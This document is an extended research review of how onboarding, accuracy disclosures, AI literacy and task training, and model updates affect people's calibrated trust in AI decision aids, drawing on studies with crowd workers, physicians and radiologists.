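The researchers infer from the larger figures that participants noticed how good the predictions in their set were, but some of this effect is automatic. Suppose the AI is 60% accurate on one set and 90% accurate on another, and everybody gives a rating of 70 without paying any attention. People with the first set are then off by 10 points and people with the second by 20, so the set accounts for differences in calibration even though nobody responded to it. The ratings themselves don't have this problem, and there the cases mattered only slightly more than the onboarding.

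Ventura and colleagues had also expected calibration to improve with experience, but found no evidence that it did. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, or 3 points over the session, and this trend was no longer significant once the statistical model included the onboarding version. They couldn't get reliable results from the statistical models that would have tested changes in calibration directly. Only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants had little to learn from. The result is therefore weak evidence against learning from experience in general, but it suggests that people don't become better calibrated just by looking at more predictions.

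### Preparing people for an assistant that is often wrong

A limitation can also be stated as a number, which can lower people's expectations. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) built an email assistant that highlights meeting requests and offers to add the meetings to the user's calendar. They set its accuracy at 50% because people in a pilot had expected about 75%. According to the theory behind the study, people are dissatisfied when a product falls short of their expectations, so more realistic expectations should make them more accepting.

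The researchers designed three ways to prepare people: a gauge showing 50% accuracy, an explanation with example sentences, and a slider for choosing between more detections and fewer. In the first study, with 116 participants after exclusions, those who saw the gauge expected 68% accuracy, compared with 79% among those who did not. The gauge lowered expectations, but they remained well above the 50% it showed.

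In the second study, 325 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. Half of them had a version that gave eight false alarms and missed two meeting requests, while the other half had one that gave two false alarms and missed eight requests. Both versions were right on 10 of the 20 emails, but people rated the first as 71% accurate and the second as 58%. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people rated the first higher because a false alarm is easy to ignore, whereas a missed request means reading the email carefully and scheduling the meeting by hand. So even people who have used a system may have a poor idea of its accuracy, because they notice the errors that make extra work for them.

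Preparation made people more accepting of the version that missed requests. On a seven-point scale, acceptance averaged 5.2 among people who had seen one of the three designs and 4.6 among those who had seen none. People were fairly satisfied with the other version even without preparation, and preparation made no significant difference there.

Acceptance is a questionable goal for a system that is wrong half the time, and prepared users handled the emails no faster or more accurately. Of the three designs, the slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, although the assistant's detections were fixed in advance, so moving the slider presumably didn't change them. Preparation can evidently make people more forgiving without teaching them anything true about the system.

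### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examined how much the accuracy figure people were given at the start still matters once they have used a model. In three experiments, nearly 3,800 crowd workers read about people at speed-dating events and predicted whether each would want to see their date again. The workers then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

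In the first experiment, 1,994 workers either heard nothing about the model's accuracy or heard that it had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data. They all saw the same 40 predictions. After the first 20, a screen told them how many they had got right and that the model had got 80% right. This is how much of the variation between workers the stated accuracy explained:

| Measure | Before the feedback | After the feedback |
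|---|---|---|
| How often the final answer matched the model's | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| How often people switched to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These shares depend on the square of the differences between groups, so the differences themselves shrank to a little under half their earlier size. Paying some workers 10 cents for each correct answer had no significant effect.

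To judge whether people changed their minds by a sensible amount, it helps to have a benchmark. Suppose a user starts with the belief that a model's accuracy is $b_0$ and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen $n_0$ cases herself. If she then sees $t$ cases, of which the model gets $k$ right, probability theory says that her new belief should be

$$b_t=\frac{n_0b_0+k}{n_0+t}.$$

Two users who start with different beliefs and see the same cases should therefore end up closer together, with the gap multiplied by $n_0/(n_0+t)$. If the gap roughly halves after 20 cases, then $n_0$ is about 20. Yin and colleagues measured the stated accuracies on 500 cases. If workers had known this and considered those cases fully representative, the gap should have shrunk by only 4% after 20 cases. This calculation is rough because it assumes that people follow a model in proportion to what they believe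 about it. But it suggests that workers gave each case they saw themselves much more weight than each case in the developer's test. That can be reasonable, because a model often does worse in use than in testing.

In the second experiment, workers heard that the model was 60% or 90% accurate. The stated figure no longer had a detectable effect after the model got only 55% of the first 20 cases right, but it still did when the model got all 20 right. In the third experiment, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and they still had an effect even after the model got only 55% right.

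The third experiment also shows most clearly that observed accuracy affects how often people follow a model. After the feedback, all workers saw the same predictions, but those who had learned that the model did well earlier followed it more often. An exploratory analysis suggests that people mainly compared the model's score with their own and trusted it more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

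Workers saw this "observed" accuracy only as a number on a screen and never learned whether any particular prediction was right. The experiments therefore compare two reported figures, one from the developer's test and one from the worker's own session. A doctor using a readmission classifier would not learn its accuracy on her own patients, or whether a particular prediction was right, unless her hospital tracked the outcomes. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) extended this research to models that also show their confidence in each prediction. Ventura and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that observed accuracy often outweighs both stated accuracy and confidence.

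### First impressions and slow updating

The order in which users see a model's successes and failures can also affect what they believe about it. In studies by Nourani and colleagues, people's first impressions of an AI system anchored their mental model of it and affected how much they relied on it later. Ventura and colleagues cite this research, as do Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*.

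In the skin-lesion study, people who first saw confident predictions gave much the same ratings as people who first saw unconfident ones, which seems to contradict this. But the examples differed only mildly, in how sure the AI was rather than in whether it was right. Before the task, participants could also look through more predictions to get used to the screen. They typically did so 13 times, which may have weakened any first impression.

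A first impression could last if people are slow to update it. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people in the US use a simulated assistant for three tasks, in random order. The assistant was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. For each of the ten cases in a task, participants decided whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

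At the start of each task, participants also said what they would believe after one correct answer and after one wrong one. These replies show the strength of each person's initial belief, $n_0$ in the formula. The researchers then compared each change in belief with the change the formula prescribes for that person. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 52% as far as the formula prescribes.

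Suppose a user expects 80% accuracy, holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, and then sees the AI get five out of ten right. The formula puts her new belief at 65%. If she moves only half as far, she will still expect about 72% accuracy. An unrepresentative demonstration during onboarding could therefore skew users' beliefs for quite a while.

The 52% figure is probably somewhat too low. Many participants gave inconsistent or otherwise unusable replies about hypothetical answers, and the strictest checks left 3,430 usable updates from 7,200 trials. The replies that passed must also contain errors, and noise in a benchmark makes people look less responsive to it than they are. Looser checks allowed more data and gave similar estimates of 47–49%.

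This result and the speed-dating one can both be true, although they look like opposites, because they measure people against different benchmarks. The speed-dating workers, who seemed quick to discount what they had heard, gave a developer's test less weight than its size would justify. The participants in Biswas and colleagues' study changed their minds less than their own answers implied they should.

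### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

A user may go from correcting an essay to planning a holiday in the same chatbot window. Ideally, she would form a separate opinion of the chatbot for each task. Biswas and colleagues concluded that people carry their expectations over from one task to the next. They found that people who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief about 3 points higher.

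That comparison doesn't establish carryover, because optimistic people give high estimates in every task. When the researchers compared each person only with herself, the effect fell to 0.4 points and was not significant. But this stricter test can hide a real effect, because a person's initial belief in the second task also influences her final belief in that task, and there are only two transitions per person.

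The random order of the tasks provides better evidence because it is unrelated to people's optimism. In an analysis in the paper's appendix, people began a task with beliefs about 0.09 points higher for each extra percentage point of the AI's accuracy in the previous task. Having done the 90% task just before, instead of the 30% one, would therefore raise the initial belief by about 5 points. Carryover seems to exist, but it is small compared with the 60-point difference in the AI's performance.

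Prior attitudes again made a larger difference. Each extra point on a five-point measure of general trust in automation was associated with an initial belief 8.4 points higher. Onboarding therefore has to correct different errors in different people, since the same warning could help someone who trusts every system but put off someone who already trusts too little.

Each 10-point rise in how accurate people thought the AI was was associated with 21% higher odds of letting it answer, while each 10-point rise in their confidence in themselves was associated with 14% lower odds. A developer whose chatbot does several jobs should probably give users a separate accuracy figure for each, and use more than one or two examples to correct a false impression.

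### What the four designs can tell us

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because the researchers gave people different evidence and measured different things.

| Study | How people could tell whether the AI was right | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | From its scores and maps, without the diagnosis | Ratings of trust and accuracy |
| Email assistant | By reading the emails | Expectations, acceptance, performance on the task |
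| Speed dating | From one total, halfway through | How often people followed the model, and stated trust |
| Three tasks | From the correct answer, after each case | Beliefs about accuracy, and whether people let the AI answer |

Disclosing a limitation lowered expectations of the email assistant but raised trust in the skin classifier. The assistant's gauge showed people a figure well below what they had expected, which would explain the drop. The distorted images showed how the classifier could fail but not how often, so someone who had assumed that such failures were common could reasonably have been reassured. A developer who wants users to trust a model less should therefore tell them how often it fails, because just describing a weakness may not lower their trust.

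The findings about experience are also compatible, because people changed their minds when they learned how often the AI had been right and mostly did not when they had to guess. A trial period is therefore much more useful if it shows users the correct answers.

None of this shows that disclosure improves decisions. In the skin-lesion study, nobody had to decide whether to see a doctor. A rise in trust from 67 to 73 would change the decisions only of people whose threshold for acting lies between those scores. People can also use an AI differently without rating it differently, as seemed to happen in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment.

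Average ratings also can't show what Lee and See call resolution. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of cases. One user gives every prediction a trust rating of 70. Another gives the correct predictions an average of 85 and the wrong ones an average of 35, which also averages 70 overall. Both users are perfectly calibrated by the kind of benchmark Ventura and colleagues used, but only the second has some idea which predictions to question. To find out whether disclosure helps users tell which predictions to question, researchers would need to compare ratings of right and wrong predictions and record what people then do.

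## Training about AI in general and training in the task

Onboarding covers one model, but a hospital may use many, and each can change with an update. The hospital might therefore prefer staff training that carries over from one model to the next. One option is AI literacy training, which covers how AI systems work, what kinds of mistakes they make and how to check their output. Another is training in the task itself, so that staff can notice a wrong answer even if they know nothing about the AI.

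### What AI literacy can and can't teach

EU law defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit goal of teaching AI literacy. They argue that someone who doesn't understand how a system works has no principled basis for deciding when to rely on it. In a lesson they propose, students sort animal cards by their features, draw the sorting rules as a decision tree and then write the rules as code. At each stage, students use a ready-made version, modify it and then create their own.

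General knowledge of AI seems neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing when to overrule a particular model. The workers in the Marvin game knew nothing about how Marvin worked, but they learned from good evidence to overrule it on small circles. A doctor could understand decision trees thoroughly without knowing that her hospital's classifier errs on young patients with low blood pressure. General knowledge can help her decide what to ask, though. If she knows that models often do worse on patients unlike those in their training data, she can ask who was in the training data. Haritz and colleagues have not tested whether their lessons improve calibration. They also cite evidence that AI literacy tends to reduce people's trust in opaque systems. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much people trusted them before.

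General training is better suited to correcting beliefs that are wrong about nearly all models of a given kind. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of people who don't realise that a language model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached the answer. They also point out that most people can't interpret a benchmark score, and suggest that literacy programmes could include simple reports of how a model is likely to behave, which would make behaviour descriptions part of general training.

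Researchers often test AI literacy training with a quiz. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with static materials on four topics. The simulations improved overall scores on three, but the static materials sometimes did as well or better. On one set of questions that asked people to identify a problem, average scores rose from 0.37 to 0.70 with static materials and from 0.46 to 0.65 with simulations. On the topic of language models, some scores fell in every group. Even a large rise in quiz scores wouldn't show that people had become better at deciding when to follow an AI.

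Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, measured reliance directly by randomly assigning lay people to different tutorials or to none, then having them make decisions with a model's help. The tutorials varied in whether they were interactive and whether they covered the specific model people were about to use. Interactive tutorials about that model led people who were good at the task to rely on it less where they could outperform it. People who were bad at the task relied on the model about as much whichever tutorial they had.

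This result supports model-specific onboarding more than general AI literacy training. It also fits the fact that people warned about a model's errors gain little by switching to their own judgement if it is no better than the model's.

Teaching people to be critical of AI can also make them reject too much of its advice. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people debug an AI system, hoping that practice in evaluating it critically would help them rely on it more appropriately. Instead, people relied on it less afterwards. The researchers suspect that seeing the system's weaknesses early on discouraged people from using its advice.

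### Trials with physicians

The most demanding recent tests of people with AI training come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

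Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. First-choice diagnoses were also 18.3 points less accurate in the group given some faulty recommendations.

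The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, including three where the advice was sound. If the faulty advice affected only the other three, the loss on those three would be about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Among those who did, the loss on the faulty cases would then be about 40 points.

The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. But on those three cases, wrong advice could mislead the faulty-advice group, and they also lacked the correct advice that the comparison group received. A physician who spotted and ignored every error would still have lacked that help.

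A similar trial suggests how much AI help improves diagnosis. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 physicians in Pakistan who also had training in AI, including language models. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. This is close to the estimated 28-point loss on the faulty cases, though the match could be a coincidence because the trials used different participants and possibly different cases. Still, much of that loss could come from lacking useful help rather than from being misled. Measuring how much the faulty advice misled people would require a third group that diagnosed the same cases without AI.

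In the second trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. The physicians must have rejected some of its good answers, failed to ask for them or asked badly. So after general training in AI, physicians did worse when the advice was bad and didn't get the full benefit when it was good.

Neither trial can show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points to faulty advice, or 30. For the same reason, the second trial's results don't support its conclusion that there is a critical need for AI education. They show that access to a language model helped trained physicians, but it might have helped untrained physicians just as much.

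A third trial shows that trained physicians can still benefit from more specific information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced these ratings by averaging the judgements of three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

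The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. The ratings are more likely to have helped, because a physician can't work out from a single benchmark figure which three of the six recommendations are wrong. Twenty hours of general training could help her find them only by encouraging her to check all six.

Evidence from other health workers is weaker. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then worked through cases with a chatbot. They did not reliably recognise when the AI had helped them and when it had harmed their reasoning. The study was a pilot for a teaching exercise, and it provides little evidence of how the students would have done without the lecture.

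*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital. Nurses who knew more about the legal rules for AI were more likely to report using a warning system according to procedure. Those trained in AI governance also seemed to follow procedure more, but the link weakened once the researchers accounted for legal knowledge, and it was not statistically significant in a further analysis. The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't establish that training changed behaviour. Following procedure also doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, since a nurse can document an alert correctly and still misjudge the patient.

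### Why skill at the task helps

Someone who is good at a task can catch an AI's errors without knowing anything about the AI. Suppose the questions have only two possible answers, the AI's accuracy is $a$, the user's own accuracy is $h$, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the user answers each question before looking at the AI's answer, she will disagree with a wrong AI answer whenever she is right herself. The chance that the AI is wrong, given that they disagree, is

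$$\frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a)+a(1-h)}.$$

For an AI that is 80% accurate, this gives:

| User's own accuracy | Share of the AI's errors she disagrees with | Share of its correct answers she disagrees with | Chance that the AI is wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| 75% | 75% | 25% | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 69% |

As the user improves, she notices more of the AI's errors and questions fewer of its correct answers, so her disagreement with the AI, once a poor reason to overrule it, becomes a good one.

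Task skill alone doesn't produce complementarity. If a skilled user overrules the AI every time they disagree, her final answers are the same as they would be without it. To do better than either would alone, she has to overrule the AI in some disagreements and defer to it in others. She could decide based on how sure she is of her own answer and what she knows about the AI's weaknesses, so task training and onboarding can each make the other more valuable.

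In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach people to spot fake hotel reviews using patterns that a model had found. Cabrera and colleagues also used this task. A mention of "Chicago", for example, can be a sign of a fake, which few readers would guess. Lai and colleagues built tutorials from the model's patterns and examples, and tested them in large, preregistered randomised experiments.

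The tutorials made people more accurate, though still much less accurate than the model. Tutorials based on a simple model worked better than those based on complex deep learning models, presumably because people can apply the simple model's patterns more easily. The researchers suggest that the task may be too hard to learn from a short tutorial.

The table above assumes that the user's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, so it leaves out the risk that a user who learns the task from the AI will also learn its mistakes. Suppose a tutorial raises a user's accuracy from 60% to 80% by teaching her to judge reviews exactly as the AI does. She is now better at the task, but she no longer disagrees with any of the AI's errors, whereas before the tutorial she disagreed with 60% of them. If she learns that "Chicago" suggests a fake, she and the AI will both misjudge a genuine review that mentions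 the city.

Model-driven tutorials are therefore best for people who will work without the AI. For people who will check its answers, it would be safer to base task training on other sources, such as experienced colleagues or cases with confirmed outcomes. A tutorial could also show cases where the model's patterns fail. Lai and colleagues recommend covering a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

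### Experienced people with a wrong suggestion

Research on radiologists fits the idea that skill protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

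| Radiologist's experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups scored within 3 points of each other when the AI's suggestions were good, but the most experienced group scored about 26 points higher than the least experienced when the suggestions were bad. A hospital that checked its radiologists' results only while the AI was working well might wrongly conclude that experience no longer mattered.

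Still, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Experience is also different from training, and experienced radiologists may differ in other ways, such as being more willing to contradict a machine. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made all the radiologists more trusting.

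*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found a smaller gap in a harder task. Clinicians using a decision-support system diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when its suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The people who most need an AI's help are often the least able to notice its mistakes. The researchers expect inexperienced clinicians to benefit most from such a system, but only if it is highly accurate.

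Skill also helps only if people judge it accurately. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial intended to correct people's view of their own ability. Overall, the tutorial did not significantly change their reliance on the AI or their accuracy. People who had overestimated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, but those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed worse. Those who had judged themselves accurately changed little.

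Luck could explain part of this pattern. Suppose a woman usually gets four answers out of six right and expects to do so again, but has a bad round and gets two. She will appear to overestimate herself, and she will probably do better in the next round with or without a tutorial. Someone who has a lucky first round will appear to underestimate herself and will probably do worse in the next. If the effects are real, though, developers should measure people's self-assessment before trying to change it, because the same lesson could help one user and harm another.

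### Practising with what the model doesn't know

In some jobs, the user's main advantage over the model is information it lacks. A child-welfare worker who takes a call about possible neglect has to decide whether to send an investigator. A model may give her a risk score based on official records, but the score doesn't reflect what the caller has just told her. Similarly, the doctor with the readmission classifier may know that her patient isn't taking his medicine.

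In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami and colleagues (2023) define "critical use" as the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge the person has and the AI lacks. In a randomised online experiment, they had novices practise screening reports of child maltreatment with the help of an AI's risk score. Nobody's safety depended on the answers, and the novices could work through cases much faster than on the job. With practice, they began to disagree with the AI in ways that resembled experienced workers' disagreements. Their written explanations showed that they were using the case narratives, which the model had no access to.

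Resembling experienced workers is a weaker standard than being right, because those workers may share a bias or a bad habit. But being right can't be the standard here because, as with Benk and Sokol's hiker, a correct prediction doesn't settle what the person should do. A score might accurately predict that a child will end up in care without showing whether an investigation today would help. It therefore makes sense to judge the reasons people give as well as their final choices, although this takes more work.

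Probability theory shows what learners need to practise. Suppose the score implies a 20% chance of some later harm, which is odds of 1 to 4. The caller then mentions something that is three times as common in families where that harm occurs as in other families. The new odds are

$$\frac{1}{4}\times 3=\frac{3}{4},$$

which is a probability of about 43%. The calculation is valid only if the score doesn't already reflect what the caller said. If the caller mentions an earlier investigation that is in the official records, the model has probably taken it into account, and a worker who raises her estimate because of it counts it twice.

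So even this kind of training requires some facts about the particular model, above all a list of its inputs. A trainer could use that list to include practice cases where the worker's extra information is new to the model and others where the model already has it. Google's team had to reword its questions before engineers described what their model left out.

### Choosing the training

These kinds of training address different causes of bad decisions, so it makes sense to find the cause first.

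| Why the user decides badly | Training that addresses it | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| She has false beliefs about AI in general, such as that a chatbot's explanation shows how it reached its answer | AI literacy | It can raise quiz scores. The physician trials had no untrained group. |
| She doesn't know where this particular model fails | Onboarding to that model | IntegrAI's lessons helped with traffic lights but not exam questions. An interactive tutorial about the model helped people who were already good at the task. |
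| She can't tell a wrong answer from a right one | Task training | Tutorials on fake reviews raised accuracy. Experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions better. |
| She misjudges her own ability | Feedback on her own accuracy | It helped people who overestimated themselves and harmed those who underestimated themselves. |
| She ignores information that the model lacks | Practice in critical use | In one experiment, novices came to disagree with the AI much as experienced workers do. |

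If radiologists accept a model's mistakes on dense breast tissue because they can't see the lesions either, teaching them how neural networks work won't help. They need more practice at reading such images, or a second test such as ultrasound. If they can see the lesions but stop looking once the model reports nothing, a warning about dense tissue might be enough.

How long the benefits last could also affect the choice, but there is very little evidence on this. The physician trials tested people once and did not check what they remembered months later. Even if people remember a description of a model's weaknesses, the next update can make it outdated. Skill at reading mammograms is useful with any model, but people may lose it if the AI does most of the reading, so they may need regular practice without the AI.

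A better trial would randomly assign physicians to training or no training, give some in each group faulty advice, and repeat the test a few months later. It would have to be much larger than the existing ones. The trial by Qazi and colleagues estimated the loss from 44 physicians, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. If 44 trained and 44 untrained physicians took the same test, the difference between their losses would have a standard error of about 4.1 points. Such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if training cut the loss by 11 or 12 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 7-point benefit would take roughly 240 physicians. Training half of them for 20 hours each would take about 2,400 hours, which is a lot for one trial but far less than training every doctor in a health service with a course that may not work.

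## Keeping descriptions and training accurate after release

A behaviour description is true of one version of a model, used on a certain mix of cases for a certain purpose. If any of these changes, the description can become false, and so can what users learned in onboarding.

Sometimes the cases change while the model stays the same. In the worked example at the start, hard cases were a fifth of the total and the AI was 84% accurate overall. If a hospital starts receiving sicker patients and the hard cases rise to two-fifths, overall accuracy falls to 73%, but the figures for the two subgroups, 95% and 40%, are still correct. Subgroup descriptions therefore stay accurate better than a single overall figure when the mix of cases changes. They become inaccurate if the cases within a subgroup change, for example if a new scanner makes dense breast tissue look different.

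An organisation may also use the tool for a new task. Suppose the hospital starts using its readmission classifier to decide which patients can go home early. The classifier was trained on patients who stayed until their doctors thought them ready, so nobody knows how often it is wrong about patients who leave sooner. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, propose a four-level scale for how thoroughly developers have examined a system. They rate a system only for a particular task, which seems right, because there may be good evidence that a chatbot summarises reliably but none that it answers questions about nuclear science reliably.

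### Updates that make a model better and its users worse

Descriptions and training probably become inaccurate most often because the model is updated. In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) describes a readmission classifier that is 95% accurate. After a year, a doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients, and she doesn't know this.

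This can leave the doctor worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the old model was weak only on young patients with low blood pressure. The doctor judges those patients herself, with 80% accuracy, and follows the model on everyone else.

| Patients | Number | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low blood pressure | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Elderly | 300 | 300 | 280 |
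| Others | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 980 |

With the old model, the doctor gets 980 patients right, 80 of the young ones and all 900 of the others. If she keeps her habits after the update, she gets 960 right. She makes 20 mistakes by accepting wrong answers about elderly patients and 20 by overruling the model on young patients, where it is now always right. Her accuracy falls by two percentage points even though the model's has risen by three. She would do better to follow the new model on every patient.

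Bansal measures this kind of disruption with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model gets right}}.$$

In the example, both models are right on 930 patients and the old one was right on 950, so the score is about 98%. This is the lowest score possible for these two accuracies, because the new model makes only 20 errors and so can be wrong on at most 20 of the 950 patients the old one got right. The score will therefore be high for accurate models even when an update does real damage, so the developer also needs to check where the new errors fall. Under Bansal's stricter definition, which accounts for this, an update is compatible with a particular user if it introduces no errors on cases where she trusts the model.

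Bansal tested the idea in a longer, 150-round version of the Marvin game. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the pattern of errors narrowed, for example from all blue squares to only small blue squares, so Marvin made no new mistakes. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. The first group's scores improved. Until the second group learned the new pattern, they scored lower than Bansal estimated they would have without the update.

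That estimate extrapolates from an earlier experiment, on the assumption that workers had nothing more to learn after round 75. If they would have kept improving, the incompatible update did more harm than the comparison suggests, and the compatible update did less good.

Workers had something to learn even after the compatible update. A worker who overruled Marvin on every blue square was still safe, but she was now checking large blue squares unnecessarily. Users miss some of an update's benefit when they rely on an old description of a weakness that has since shrunk, whereas a new, undescribed weakness leads them into errors.

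### Training models to keep their old successes

Ordinary retraining does little to protect compatibility. Bansal trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and compared the two versions:

| Task | Compatibility, simple model | Compatibility, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | 72% | 53% |
| Predicting loan default | 66% | 63% |
| Predicting death in hospital | 40% | 76% |

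These scores are probably much worse than those of most real updates, since few developers would release a model trained on 200 examples. The 40% also implies that the models were often wrong. If the newer one was at least as accurate as the older, the older one was right on at most about 62% of cases.

Developers can improve compatibility by changing what the new model is penalised for in training. If $L$ is the usual penalty for a bad prediction, Bansal's version is

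$$L_c=L+\lambda\cdot\mathbf 1[h_1(x)=y]\cdot L,$$

where the middle term is 1 if the old model was right on that case and 0 otherwise. With $\lambda=2$, a mistake on a case that the old model got right counts three times as much as any other mistake. On all three tasks, Bansal could raise compatibility a fair way with little loss of accuracy, but pushing it further became expensive. Training the new model to imitate the old one's predictions worked less well, partly because it also copied the old one's mistakes.

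The later paper *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses updates that add new categories, which are especially likely to make a model fail on cases it used to get right. Its method is designed to keep the original categories clearly separated from one another, but the model may learn the new ones less well. All these methods are for developers who train their own models, so a hospital that buys a model can only ask its supplier to report the new errors.

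### Updates to language models

Language models can also get worse at some tasks when an update improves them on average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of fairly small open models, such as Llama 3 and 3.1. The five main updates raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 points. But on a set of 164 programming problems, each updated model failed between 10 and 17 that the older version had solved.

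Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would identify such cases at the moment of use. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence was a good sign of a broken answer, but only if the researchers already knew that the old model had been right. Without that knowledge, which users also lack, it did little better than chance. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Of the three examples they highlight, only one produced a clear net gain, of about three programming problems. Developers therefore can't yet rely on a tool to warn users about individual update errors, and have to look for patterns by testing both versions.

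An update can change a model's behaviour without affecting whether its answers are correct. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined how well versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 met various requirements, such as writing text that is easy to skim. Performance got worse in 22.9% of the comparisons between versions, and large drops were almost twice as common when the prompt didn't mention the requirement. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for instance, was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. This suggests that descriptions of a model's default habits go out of date faster than descriptions of how well it follows explicit instructions. A company that builds on somebody else's model can reduce the risk by writing the behaviour it depends on into the prompt.

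### A maintenance cycle

None of the studies in this report followed a set of behaviour descriptions through several updates, so the following procedure rests on reasoning more than on evidence:

1. **Keep a record behind every statement.** It should include the model version, the date, the test cases, the number of errors and the places where users can read the statement.
2. **Decide what triggers a review.** A new version always should, as should a new use or a marked change in the cases. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the team should run a fixed set of test cases on a schedule.
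3. **Rerun the subgroup tests.** The old test cases make the versions comparable, and a fresh sample shows whether users' cases have changed.
4. **Compare the versions case by case.** The team should count how many answers the update fixed and how many it broke, above all among cases where users have learned to rely on the model.
5. **Keep, rewrite or withdraw each statement.** The same goes for the onboarding lessons based on it.
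6. **Tell existing users what changed**, and check that they have understood.

The fourth step takes little extra work and is much more informative than two accuracy figures. If an update fixes $f$ answers in a subgroup and breaks $b$, a rough test of whether the change is real is

$$z=\frac{f-b}{\sqrt{f+b}},$$

where a value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. Suppose the old model was right on 150 of 250 cases (60%), and users are 70% accurate on such cases themselves. If the update fixes 30 answers and breaks 20, then $z$ is 1.4, and the team should leave the description alone. If it fixes 50 and breaks 10, $z$ is 5.2 and accuracy is now 76%. The advice to overrule the model is out of date, although the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 81%, so it is only likely, not certain, that users should now defer.

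| What the new tests show | What to do |
|---|---|
| The weakness is about the same | Keep the description and update its date and version |
| The weakness is smaller, but users are still more accurate | Change the figure |
| The model is now at least as accurate as users | Withdraw the warning and tell users that they can stop overruling the model |
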